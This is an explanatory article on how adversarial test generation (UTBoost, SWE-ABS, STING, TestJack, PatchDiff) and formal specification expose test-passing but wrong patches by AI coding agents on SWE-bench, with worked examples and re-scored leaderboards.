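# Adversarial tests and formal verification as second checks on code written by AI agents

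## What does passing a test suite show, and what is a second check?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository of source code, runs commands and edits files over many steps to complete a programming task. Benchmarks usually run a fixed set of tests on the agent's finished edits, called a patch, and count the task as solved if every test passes. Some patches pass every test but are still wrong, so researchers have begun to add a second check. Adversarial tests are further tests, often written by another language model, designed to expose errors in patches that have already passed. In formal verification, someone states in logic what the code must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code does it for every permitted input.

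### How a benchmark scores a patch

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built 2,294 benchmark tasks from real maintenance work on 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers propose to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue (typically a bug report or feature request), and changed the project's test files. They then separated the developers' code changes, known as the reference fix or gold patch, from the test changes.

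For each task, SWE-bench ran the test files that the developers had edited, once without the reference fix and once with it. Tests that failed without the fix and passed with it are listed as FAIL_TO_PASS and show whether a patch resolves the issue. Tests that passed both times are listed as PASS_TO_PASS and check whether a patch breaks things that already worked. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Because all of them come from the files the developers edited, even the pass-to-pass tests cover only part of the project.

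An agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from just before the developers' fix. It does not see the tests, so they are called hidden tests. After the agent finishes, the scoring program restores the snapshot, adds the developers' test changes, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files. The patch resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. The resolve rate is the share of tasks an agent resolves.

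A very small pilot in *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows how the two lists catch different failures. Claude Code made one attempt at each of five tasks from the astronomy library astropy and resolved one. Two of its failed patches kept every existing test passing but missed the required change. The other two broke five and seven previously passing tests, respectively.

Most of the scores that companies have quoted come from a subset of 500 tasks, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, three reviewers to a task, and drew the 500 from those that no reviewer had marked as seriously flawed. The reviewers rated two faults on a fixed scale, issues too vague to work from and tests that would fail a valid solution. They could report tests that were too easy to pass only in a free-text field. The "Verified"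 label is therefore very limited evidence that a task's tests are strict enough to catch wrong solutions. By September 2025 the public leaderboard for this subset held 133 entries, most of them from industry, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026).

### Test-passing patches and correct patches

A test-passing patch is one that passes the hidden tests. The older literature on automatic program repair calls it plausible. A correct patch does what was requested in every situation where the program has to work. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that inferring correctness from passing tests depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether their expected results are valid, and the environment in which they run.

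Testers call the source of those expected results the oracle. It may be an assertion that a developer typed into a test file, the output of the reference fix, or a reviewer's judgement. More test runs cover more inputs, but they don't correct a bad oracle, and comparing more outputs with wrong expected results only produces more wrong verdicts.

Any check on a patch, whether a test suite or a proof, can go wrong in two ways:

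| | The patch is correct | The patch is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The check passes it** | right verdict | false acceptance |
| **The check fails it** | false rejection | right verdict |

False acceptance raises an agent's resolve rate and false rejection lowers it, so a score can look reasonable while containing both errors. False rejection is easy to underestimate because a failing test looks like proof that the code is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A correct fix that uses any other name for the function fails with an import error before any tests run.

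OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, a sixth of the benchmark. The company chose the 138 because models failed on them, so the percentage can't be assumed to hold for the other 362. OpenAI said it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of these flaws and signs that models had seen the fixes in training.

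*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes passing the developers' tests as a "necessary but insufficient" condition for correctness. It is insufficient, but it isn't necessary either, since a correct fix to the pylint issue can fail. The paper itself includes another example, the developers' test for astropy task 13033, which compares an error message word for word even though the reported problem was only that the old message misled people. This is one of two tasks in the five-task pilot where Claude Code "missed" the required change, and here it may have missed only the wording.

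### A worked example: Django 10973

Django is a Python framework for building websites. It includes a command that opens psql, the command-line client of the PostgreSQL database, and logs in with the password from the site's settings. The old code wrote that password to a temporary file for psql to read. In *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, Bowring proposed the simpler method of putting the password in the environment variable `PGPASSWORD` instead of writing it to a file. Environment variables are named pieces of text that a program can read when it starts, and Python's `subprocess.run` function lets the caller choose them for the program it starts. The three-sentence description of the proposal does not discuss what type of value a password may be.

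The developers' change, *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*, sets the variable like this:

```python
subprocess_env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Many agents wrote nearly the same thing, with one difference:

```python
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The call to `str` turns the password into a string, because `subprocess.run` accepts only strings in environment variables. If the settings contain the password as the number 123456, without quotation marks, the agents' version stops with an error before opening psql.

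The hidden tests try the passwords `somepassword`, `some:password` and `sésame`. All three are already strings, and `str` leaves strings unchanged. The code therefore behaves the same with or without the conversion, and no assertion about the result could distinguish the two versions. Yu and colleagues found 25 agent patches that omit the conversion and pass the tests. One came from the agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, which was then at the top of the leaderboard.

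A stronger test would supply a number such as 123456 and check what the code does with it. The existing tests replace `subprocess.run` with a stand-in that records what it receives without starting anything, and the stand-in accepts numbers as well as strings. If the new test only checked for a crash, all 25 patches would pass again. It has to compare the recorded value with the string `'123456'` to fail the patches without `str`.

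A specification would describe every password at once. Write E for Django's own environment variables and E′ for the ones that psql receives. A first attempt might read:

> For every password p in the settings other than the empty string, E′(PGPASSWORD) = str(p), and E′(k) = E(k) for every other variable k.

No proof of this exists for the agents' version, because a number is not equal to the string of its digits. But the developers' version does not satisfy it either. Python treats the number 0 as false, so the line `if passwd` skips a password of 0 and `PGPASSWORD` is never set. Hardly anyone has 0 as a database password, but whoever writes the specification must still decide whether to exclude that case or call the reference fix faulty. The verdict also depends on the precondition, the part of a specification that defines which inputs it covers. If the precondition limits p to strings,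 the two versions behave the same and the missing `str` is not a fault.

Yu and colleagues count the 25 patches as wrong because `subprocess.run` needs strings. But Bowring's description doesn't mention numbers, and the code that the developers removed called a string-only method on the password, so a numeric password would have failed there too. The agents broke nothing that used to work. The stronger test exposes 25 false acceptances if the reference fix is the oracle, but a reader who takes the issue text as the oracle could call the same 25 verdicts false rejections. The case is very good evidence that the original tests miss a real difference in behaviour, but weaker evidence that 25 agents failed to do what the issue required.

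The problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues recount two studies from 2015. Qi, Long and colleagues re-ran patches produced by early repair programs and found that some passed their tests but damaged the software. Smith, Barr and colleagues used separately written tests to show that patches by novice human programmers could also overfit. In 2023 Liu, Xia and colleagues examined the problem in code written by language models with EvalPlus, which gave the HumanEval benchmark of short programming exercises about 80 times as many tests.

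### Sampling inputs and covering them all

Developers write tests mainly to confirm that their own fix works. An adversarial test is meant to find an input on which a believable patch goes wrong. SWE-ABS has a language model write wrong patches first, then tests that catch them. Like any test, an adversarial test runs the program only on particular values, so passing it does not show that the patch works on others. Each new test also needs an expected result, which in practice often comes from running the reference fix, so the test can wrongly require a quirk of the developers' code.

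A proof treats the password as an unknown p instead of running the program on particular values. It uses only what the precondition says about p, so the conclusion holds for every password that meets the precondition, including the countless strings no tester would try. A program called a verifier checks the proof. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small trusted part of the software checks each step.

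A specification is also an oracle that someone has to write, and a proof does not cover behavior that the specification omits. For example, Django ignores the interrupt signal from Ctrl-C while psql is running and restores normal handling afterwards. The password specification above does not cover this, so a patch that failed to restore normal handling could still satisfy it for every password. One of Django's ordinary tests would catch the error.

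### Why a lower score is not enough

Studies of adversarial tests usually report how far agents' scores fall when the new tests go in. A simple fact limits what such a fall can mean. Take a fixed set of patches, and let A(T) be the patches that pass every test in a suite T. Now add new tests N. A patch that passes the larger suite has, among other things, passed T, so

A(T ∪ N) ⊆ A(T).

For a fixed set of patches, adding tests can lower the number accepted or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. This is true whatever the new tests contain, as long as they give the same result on every run. A single test that always fails would bring every agent's score to zero. If the new tests reject w wrong patches and c correct ones, the count falls by w + c, and you can't tell from the total how many of the rejected patches were wrong. Yu and colleagues had to check by hand, and found that their generated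 tests for 53 of the 500 Verified tasks depended on peculiarities of the reference fix. They then corrected those tests. If an agent sees the new tests and revises its patch, the count can also rise, because the new patch may be better or worse than the old one.

Loosening tests has the opposite bias, since it can only raise the number of accepted patches or leave it unchanged. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models flag Verified tasks whose tests check details that the issue leaves open. A model then loosened those tests, and 61% of the 2,186 patches that had failed them now passed. That figure alone could mean that the original tests were unfair or that the new ones were too weak. So Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, where only 29% of the failed patches then passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is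 better evidence of unfair tests than the 61% alone, although it does not show that any single patch is correct.

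## How are tests built to catch wrong patches, and how far do scores fall?

In SWE-Bench+ (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues became the first researchers to re-check agents' test-passing patches, which they did by reading them. The patches came from an early agent, SWE-agent running GPT-4, and had passed the hidden tests. The researchers set aside patches that passed only because the tests were weak, and patches for issues whose text gave away the solution. This cut the agent's resolve rate from 12.47% to 3.97%, as Yao, Wang and colleagues report in *TestJack* (2026). But a patch that copies its solution from the issue may be correct, so the fall doesn't measure how many patches were wrong.

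Reading patches is slow, and someone has to do it again for every new agent, but a test can be reused on any number of patches. Three projects have therefore had language models write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified: UTBoost in 2025, and SWE-ABS and STING in 2026. All three use the developers' own patch as the oracle, keeping a new test only if that patch passes it.

### UTBoost and the test-log parser

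In *UTBoost* (2025), Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose where new tests should go, first picking files, then functions or classes, then lines. The model then wrote tests for that spot, 61 times per task at different settings of randomness. Each test ran on two copies of the project, one with the reference fix (P) and one with an agent's patch (P′). If both patches resolve the issue, the tests T should give the same results on both:

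P(T) = P′(T).

Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the patch and the test and decided whether the original tests had missed something.

One such case comes from seaborn, a Python plotting library. The issue is a request to make `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to data, handle missing values in x or y. The developers' test removes values from both columns in the same rows, while the new test removes a value from x only. The reference fix drops every row where either value is missing. A patch by IBM's SWE-1.0 agent drops missing values from each column separately. On the new test, this leaves columns of different lengths, and the code stops with an error.

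UTBoost found 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks with insufficient tests. Agents had written 584 patches for those tasks that passed the original tests, and UTBoost's new tests rejected 92 of them.

SWE-bench also gave wrong verdicts because it misread test logs. After a test run, a short program called a parser reads the log to work out which tests passed. Django prints some results over two lines, with the test's name on the first and a description followed by "ok" on the second. The parser took the text before "ok" as the name, so it recorded a test called "Regression for #9362". Yu and colleagues repaired the parser, which changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and showed that 79 patches recorded as passing had actually failed. Together the two corrections caught 169 patches, including two that both caught.

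Wu and colleagues rightly keep these corrections separate, because a parser fault misreports the results of tests that did run, and adding tests doesn't fix it. Parser faults accounted for almost half of UTBoost's corrections on Verified. Similar faults later turned up in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. When Dan, Da and colleagues revised it in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), they found that one parser had assigned tests to the wrong file and dropped failures, which affected 47 tasks.

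The effect on scores was small. On the December 2024 leaderboard, the top agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the agent that had been second.

### SWE-ABS, first stage: covering the code around the fix

Boxi Yu, who led UTBoost, also led the much more aggressive SWE-ABS. For each task, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the issue, the reference fix, the developers' tests and a copy of the repository with the fix already applied. They instructed it to write a new test file covering as many corner cases as it could, and to change the input or expected output of any failing test until the test passed. The fix's behavior therefore becomes the expected result, even in corner cases the developers got wrong.

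Because the model has seen the fix, it can also write tests for details that no other correct patch would share. In the next step, which the researchers call decoupling, it searches its tests for exact error messages, orderings the issue doesn't require, and other ties to the reference code. It then makes those tests more general and checks that the reference fix still passes them.

Decoupling helps only partly. For astropy 13033, the task about a misleading error message, the model first wrote a test that compared the whole message word for word. The rewritten test checks only that the message contains "expected", "found", "first column" and the names of two columns. It accepts many more wordings, but a patch that reported plainly that a required column was missing would still fail.

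The third step, program slicing, picks out the lines of code that the fix affects or relies on. Starting from each changed line, a forward slice follows the variables that the line sets to the places that use them. A backward slice follows the variables that the line uses to the places that set them. From the line that sets `PGPASSWORD` in Django 10973, for instance, the backward slice would lead to the line that reads the password from the settings, and the forward slice to the call that starts psql. The relevant lines are

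L_rel = (L_fwd ∪ L_bwd) ∩ L_exec,

where L_exec leaves out comments, blank lines and anything else that doesn't run. The slices stay within the function or class that the fix changes. This keeps them short, but effects elsewhere in the project go unnoticed.

In the last step of this stage, a coverage tool records which relevant lines the new tests run. The model then gets a list of the lines no test reached and writes more tests to reach them.

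### SWE-ABS, second stage: wrong patches that reveal missing tests

A test can run a line without checking that it is correct. The developers' tests for Django 10973 always ran the line that sets the password, but still accepted 25 patches that left out the conversion to a string. The second stage therefore produces wrong patches on purpose, to find values and assertions that distinguish them from the reference fix.

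Testers call a deliberately altered program a mutant. Traditional tools make mutants with fixed rules, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and most of them look nothing like a programmer's mistake. SWE-ABS instead prompts a language model for a patch that concerns the same issue and passes the developers' tests but behaves wrongly in some situation. It makes at most two of these mutants per task.

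Astropy 14365 shows what a good mutant looks like. Astropy reads a data format called QDP in which the word NO marks a missing value, and the issue says that capitals should not matter. The reference fix converts each value to capitals before comparing it:

```python
if v.upper() == "NO":
```

The mutant lists two spellings:

```python
if v == "NO" or v == "no":
```

The developers' tests contain only those two spellings, so the mutant passes. It goes wrong on "No".

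Three language models then vote on whether each mutant is related to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference fix, meaning that it behaves the same. The majority decides, and mutants unrelated to the issue drop out. The vote on equivalence is necessary because the model that writes the mutants does not always introduce the error it describes. For a matplotlib task, it described a subtle error in how the code switches on grid lines, but its patch matched the reference fix except for a missing comment. In a sample of 100 mutants, the vote on equivalence agreed with human labels 98% of the time.

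Let P_rel be the mutants that remain and T_cov the tests from the first stage. Write p ⊨ T_cov if mutant p passes all of those tests and p ⊭ T_cov if it fails at least one. Two sets of mutants reveal a fault in the tests:

P_FN = {p ∈ P_rel : p is equivalent to the reference fix, and p ⊭ T_cov}

P_FP = {p ∈ P_rel : p is not equivalent to the reference fix, and p ⊨ T_cov}

P_FN contains false rejections, which are correct mutants that the tests reject because at least one test is too strict. The model loosens the tests that rejected each mutant until both the mutant and the reference fix pass. P_FP contains false acceptances, which are wrong mutants that pass the tests. For each of these, the model gets up to three attempts to write a test that the reference fix passes and the mutant fails. The final suite consists of the first-stage tests, with the strict ones loosened, plus the new tests.

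SWE-ABS may reject correct patches because it counts a patch as "equivalent" only if it behaves like the reference fix. If an issue leaves some behaviour open and a mutant makes a different but reasonable choice, the voters should label it non-equivalent, and SWE-ABS will then write a test to reject it. The voters are told to treat a changed parameter as irrelevant if the issue never specified its value, which guards against one form of this error. But the loosening step protects only patches that do the same thing as the reference fix in different code.

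### What happened to the scores

Yu and colleagues collected the patches of the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard as of 31 December 2025. Of these patches, 11,041 had passed the original tests, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of those (19.78%). The rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks, which the researchers call strengthened tasks.

The new tests rejected 2,184 previously passing patches out of 15,000 attempts (30 agents with 500 tasks each). This lowered the mean resolve rate by 14.56 percentage points, from 73.6% to 59.0%. Individual agents' rates fell by 10.6 to 18.4 points. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code went from 78.80% to 62.20% and dropped from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview moved from second place to first with 65.40%.

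All 30 agents changed rank, which sounds more dramatic than it is. Only 8.4 points had separated the first from the thirtieth, and four agents had been tied at 71.20%. When the researchers ran UTBoost's tests on the same patches, scores fell by just 0.70 points on average and 24 agents still changed rank. Spearman's rank correlation is a better measure because it takes account of how far each agent moved. With n agents, and d_i the change in rank of agent i, it is

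ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

On a scale where 1 means that the agents' order stayed the same, the value was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with those of SWE-ABS. Agents near the top mostly stayed near the top, but a lead of two or three points on the original leaderboard was very little evidence that one agent was better than another.

Yu and colleagues also re-scored 29 models that all ran with the same simple set of command-line tools. Stronger models lost more points because they had more passes to lose, but they tended to lose a smaller share of their passes. Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 74.40% to 58.00%, losing 22% of its passes, while GPT-5 nano fell from 34.80% to 22.80%, losing 34%.

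To see whether harder tasks have better tests, the researchers applied their method to a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, using patches from 13 agents. The best agent scored only 45.89% on Pro as a whole, but the new tests still lowered resolve rates on the sample by an average of 16.46 points. The researchers strengthened the tests for 97 of the 150 tasks (64.7%), compared with 50.2% on Verified. These two rates aren't directly comparable, because the Pro sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had passed, and a task that no agent has passed can't count as strengthened. The 500 Verified tasks had no such filter. The sample is still good evidence that a benchmark can be hard for agents and yet accept many patches that stricter tests would reject. The share of tasks strengthened also varied a lot by language, from 49 of 65 in Python to 2 of 11 in TypeScript.

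### Which part of the method does the work?

In an ablation, researchers run a method with some of its parts left out. Yu and colleagues did this on Verified:

| Tests in use | Tasks strengthened | Mean fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests only | 190 | 10.34 |
| Initial tests and coverage | 198 | 11.30 |
| Initial tests, coverage and mutants | 251 | 14.56 |

The coverage step adds very little to the fall in scores. Mutants add considerably more, which fits the Django and astropy examples, where the developers' tests ran the faulty line but with the wrong values. The initial tests, written before any slicing or mutants, account for about 70% of the fall, so most of the effect seems to come from showing a strong model the reference fix and asking it for corner cases.

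UTBoost strengthened only 10 tasks on the same set of patches, and Yu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS as 25.1 times better. But UTBoost wrote its tests with GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, and did not show it the reference fix. These two differences probably explain most of the gap, and the adversarial stage a smaller part, because the initial tests of SWE-ABS alone strengthened 19 times as many tasks as UTBoost.

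Which patches fail also depends on which model writes the tests. On 50 randomly chosen Verified tasks, the researchers ran the whole procedure on the same patches once with GPT-5 and once with the open model GLM-4.7. Both models strengthened the tests for 31 tasks, but agents' scores fell by a mean of 19.40 points with GPT-5 and 15.93 with GLM-4.7.

### Tests tied to the reference fix

The decoupling and loosening steps did not catch every unfair test, so the researchers had to correct the tests for 53 tasks by hand. One of these tasks, pytest 7205, was to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool for Python. With a certain option, pytest crashed when it tried to display a value made of raw bytes. The developers' fix displays such values safely and cuts the text off after 42 characters. The issue doesn't require this limit, but the generated test failed any patch that printed more.

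The main results all come from after the correction. The researchers also published what happens if one leaves the 53 tasks out:

| | Corrected tests included | 53 tasks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks strengthened | 251 | 206 |
| Patches rejected | 2,184 | 1,683 |
| Mean fall (points) | 14.56 | 11.22 |
| Rank correlation | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The 53 tasks therefore account for 501 rejected patches even after the correction, or about nine per task, compared with fewer than four per task for the other 447. The developers' tests for these tasks may have been especially weak, or the corrected tests may still be too close to the reference fix. The fall of 11.22 points is the safer figure to quote.

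Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 tasks a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues note that this figure is the share of tasks with unfair tests, not the share of rejected patches that were correct.

Two of the researchers also read 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. They found 47 with faulty logic, 35 incomplete fixes, 7 type mismatches, 6 errors at boundaries such as empty inputs, 1 off-by-one error and 4 others. In slides for the ICML conference, Yu and colleagues gave somewhat different shares: 46% logic errors, 29% incomplete fixes, 13% type mismatches and 12% boundary errors. The two readers agreed only moderately on the categories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but logic errors and incomplete fixes clearly make up most of the sample.

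Some of these patches are plainly wrong. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that copies an existing record. According to the issue, the button should depend on permission to add records instead of permission to change them, because copying creates a record. One agent required both permissions, so the button stayed hidden from users who could add records but not change them. Another agent's patch to the documentation tool Sphinx printed the Python expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which isn't valid Python. But the categories didn't include "correct after all", so the exercise assumed that every patch had an error, and how often that assumption is false is disputed.

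### STING: a higher bar for each new test

In *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (2026), Li, Xu and colleagues present STING, which also starts from altered versions of the reference fix but keeps tests more selectively. A set of 32 fixed rules produces some variants by changing one thing at a time, such as turning `>` into `>=` or making a condition always false, and GPT-5-mini writes another ten per task that resemble the work of a slightly mistaken developer. STING removes the variants that the same model judges equivalent to the fix, then runs the rest against the original tests.

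At least one variant passed every original test on 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77%). The language model's variants did so on 380 tasks and those from the fixed rules on only 50, which supports SWE-ABS's choice to rely on a model for mutation. More than half of the passing variants of both kinds changed a condition.

Li and colleagues examined a random 77 of the 385 tasks to see why the tests had missed these variants. In 43 cases, the tests tried too few inputs. In 15, they skipped a path through the code that the fix also changed, and in 13 they ran the right code but made weak assertions about the result. In the remaining 6, the failure depended on the environment. One variant for Django 10973, for example, failed only if `PGPASSWORD` already had a value.

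GPT-5-mini then writes tests that separate a surviving variant from the reference fix, and STING keeps a test only if it meets three conditions:

1. It passes on the reference fix.
2. It fails on at least one variant that survived the original tests.
3. It still passes after a program rewrites the reference fix without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. A language model must also judge that the test checks behaviour and not a detail of the reference code.

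SWE-ABS applies no equivalent of the second condition to its first-stage tests, which stay in the suite whether or not they catch anything. The third condition removed 23% of the candidates and left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. The rewrites have the same limit as the equivalent mutants in SWE-ABS. They expose a test that depends on how the code looks, but every rewritten version passes a test that demands exactly 42 characters, because they all print 42, so only the language model's judgement can keep such a test out.

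Django 11276 is a typical success for STING. The issue requires a change to how the function `escape()` writes certain characters, which another function, `urlize()`, later has to turn back before it makes links. The reference fix updates both functions. TRAE's agent updated only `escape()` and passed, because the developers' test checked only the output of `escape()`. STING made a variant with an error in `urlize()`, and the variant passed the existing tests. STING then produced a test that sends text through both functions and checks the finished link, and the agent's patch fails this test.

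Li and colleagues re-scored the ten leading agents on the Verified leaderboard with public patches, as of January 2026. The agents lost between 21 and 45 passes each, or 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. Five of them were also the top five in the SWE-ABS study, so one can compare the scores under all three sets of added tests:

| Agent | Original tests | With UTBoost | With STING | With SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
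| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 76.8% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run + Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 75.8% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

(For TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, Li and colleagues print 71.40% after STING, but their own count of 32 rejected patches gives 72.4%.)

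SWE-ABS lowers scores by roughly twice as much as STING. Either STING misses many wrong patches, or SWE-ABS rejects many correct ones, or both. SWE-ABS added effective tests to more tasks and used a larger model, which would help it find more errors, but it also had looser rules for keeping a test. No single figure should be treated as an agent's true resolve rate. For these agents, the best-supported drop seems to be the six to eight points found even under STING's stricter rules.

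### Newer agents

All of these scores come from agents from 2024 and 2025, and agents have since improved a great deal on the original tests. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard, last updated on 1 September, Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.00%, and 27 entries beat the 78.80% that had put TRAE first on the older leaderboard. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have little room left to rise.

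An agent that scores 97% would not necessarily fall by 14.56 points. Newer agents may make fewer of the mistakes that the added tests catch, or they may have seen the fixes. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 Verified tasks, yet an agent that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have worked around some of the flaws, but a model that remembers the developers' code would also be expected to pass those tasks. Such a model would do well on the strengthened tests too, because the reference fix passes all of them, so a small fall for a new model could reflect either better programming or better recall.

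The closest thing to a re-score of newer agents on Verified comes from Yao and colleagues, who used different tests. Their tool, TestJack, examines each patch before writing tests for it. An auditing agent turns the issue into a checklist of requirements, looks for places where the patch might fall short, and writes a test for each suspected fault. The test must pass on the reference fix and fail on the patch. A reviewing agent then uses only the issue, not the reference fix, to decide what is required, and discards tests of any other behaviour. If most of the models under study skip a requirement that the issue only implies, TestJack treats the omission as a fault in the issue and does not fail the patch.

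With GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort and two attempts per task, TestJack rejected 61 of 805 passing patches (7.6%) on Verified, and the resolve rate fell from 80.5% to 74.4%. On SWE-bench Pro, it rejected 219 of 751 (29.2%), and the rate fell from 51.4% to 36.4%. The fall on Verified is less than half the SWE-ABS average, even though TestJack sees the patch first. GPT-5.6 Sol may well write better patches than the agents of 2025, but TestJack also uses a narrower definition of a wrong patch, and the figures don't show how much each contributes. The 15-point fall on Pro, under the same definition, is stronger evidence that weak tests still inflate a recent model's score.

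Yao and colleagues did run SWE-ABS itself on patches from newer agents, including versions of Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on three other benchmarks. Almost all of these patches came from DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks that engineers wrote from scratch, with tests designed to accept any correct solution. SWE-ABS rejected 248 of 2,931 passing patches, or 8.5%. TestJack's full audit rejected 1,265 of the same patches and agreed with only about half of the SWE-ABS rejections. SWE-ABS writes its tests before it sees any agent's work, so it catches only the mistakes that its mutants and corner cases happen to cover. But the comparison assumes that TestJack's verdicts are correct, so it is better evidence that the two methods disagree than that SWE-ABS is wrong half the time.

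Newer agents score even higher on the revised SWE-bench Pro, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.4%. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 original tasks, but they list insufficient tests as the main fault in only 34, whereas SWE-ABS had strengthened the tests for 97 of a sample of 150. Part of the difference arises because Dan and colleagues list each task under only one fault. They also had a language model compare the tests with the instructions and the fix without running anything, and engineers then reviewed what it flagged. This method can find a task like the one from flipt, a Go project, where the tests cover only the error paths of a new cache, so a cache that never stores anything passes. It is less likely to reveal that nobody tried "No" as well as "NO". Of the 34 tasks with weak tests, the engineers added an assertion to one and removed the other 33. The 99.4% therefore comes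 from fairer tasks, but nobody has tried to strengthen their tests against wrong patches.

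## When a new test rejects a patch, is the patch really wrong?

The developers' own fix passes every test that SWE-ABS, STING and TestJack add, so a patch that fails one of them must behave differently from that fix. That difference isn't necessarily an error. The patch may make another reasonable choice where the issue leaves the behaviour open, the test may use an input that the program never had to handle, or the developers' code may have a quirk that nobody asked for.

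Django task 16667 is an example of open behaviour. A Django form field with separate menus for year, month and day crashed if a request contained an enormous number for one of them. The issue reports only the crash. The developers' fix returns the string "0-0-0" for such numbers, and the hidden test accepts nothing else. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a fix could instead return the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates. That fix would stop the crash but fail the test.

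A test can also wrongly reject a patch by using an illegal input. For example, if a function only has to work on graphs without cycles, failing on a graph with a cycle doesn't show that it is wrong. Yu and colleagues had to correct the generated tests for 53 tasks because of quirks in the reference fixes.

Sometimes a difference from the reference fix does reveal an error. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])`. One possible fix raises an error before the code treats a non-string value as a string. It stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a mix of number and string that PHP is meant to accept. The developers' new test catches this, and the test is fair because the rule about mixed arguments doesn't come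 from the reference fix. A difference shows an error only if something else, such as the issue, the documentation or the program's earlier behaviour, rules out what the patch does.

Wu and colleagues describe a study that ran generated tests on 257 patches for Java bugs, all of which earlier researchers had labelled correct. The tests raised 16 alarms, and inspection showed that ten of the patches were wrong and six alarms were false. Differences from the reference fix are therefore useful for finding wrong patches, but someone still has to check them.

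### PatchDiff: 877 patches that passed

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu checked 877 test-passing patches for SWE-bench Verified. The agent CodeStory wrote 311 of them, LearnByInteract 301 and OpenHands 265.

Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's existing tests, including those in files that SWE-bench doesn't use. They left out tests that gave unstable results on the reference fix, and ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as stray spaces. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed tests that the reference fix passed. For example, CodeStory's patch for Django 13279 changed how Django encodes session data in a way that was incompatible with the existing decoding function. These failures are strong evidence of error, because the developers fixed the same issues without changing the behaviour that these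 tests check.

Wang and colleagues then built PatchDiff, a tool for differential testing, which means running two programs on the same input and looking for a difference. PatchDiff works in four steps:

1. It runs the project's tests and records which function calls lead to the code that either patch changed. From these it picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly.
2. It shows GPT-4o-mini both patches and one of these functions, and requests a test that passes on one patch and fails on the other. It collects ten answers per function.
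3. If a test fails on both patches, the model gets up to two chances to repair it.
4. It runs each remaining test 20 times on each version of the project. A test counts only if it passes all 20 times on one version and fails at least once on the other.

PatchDiff found a difference from the reference fix in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Only 45 of these had failed the project's own tests. Another 23 patches failed the project's tests but showed no difference in PatchDiff, and the remaining 594 passed both checks.

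To see what the differences meant, Wang and colleagues drew a sample of 77 patches from the 260, not from all 877.

 

One researcher judged each patch using the issue, the project's code and the test results, and consulted a second researcher on unclear cases. They judged 22 patches wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else. For example, SymPy, an algebra library, gave an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with automatic evaluation off, even if the point had none. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points that do have imaginary coordinates. The developers Instead fixed the check itself. Of the other wrong patches, six fixed only part of the problem, three made harmful changes unrelated to the issue, and two contained plain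 mistakes, such as catching a type of exception that the code never defines. Of the four correct patches, two had failed on illegal inputs, and two differed from the reference fix only because that fix included a change the issue didn't need.

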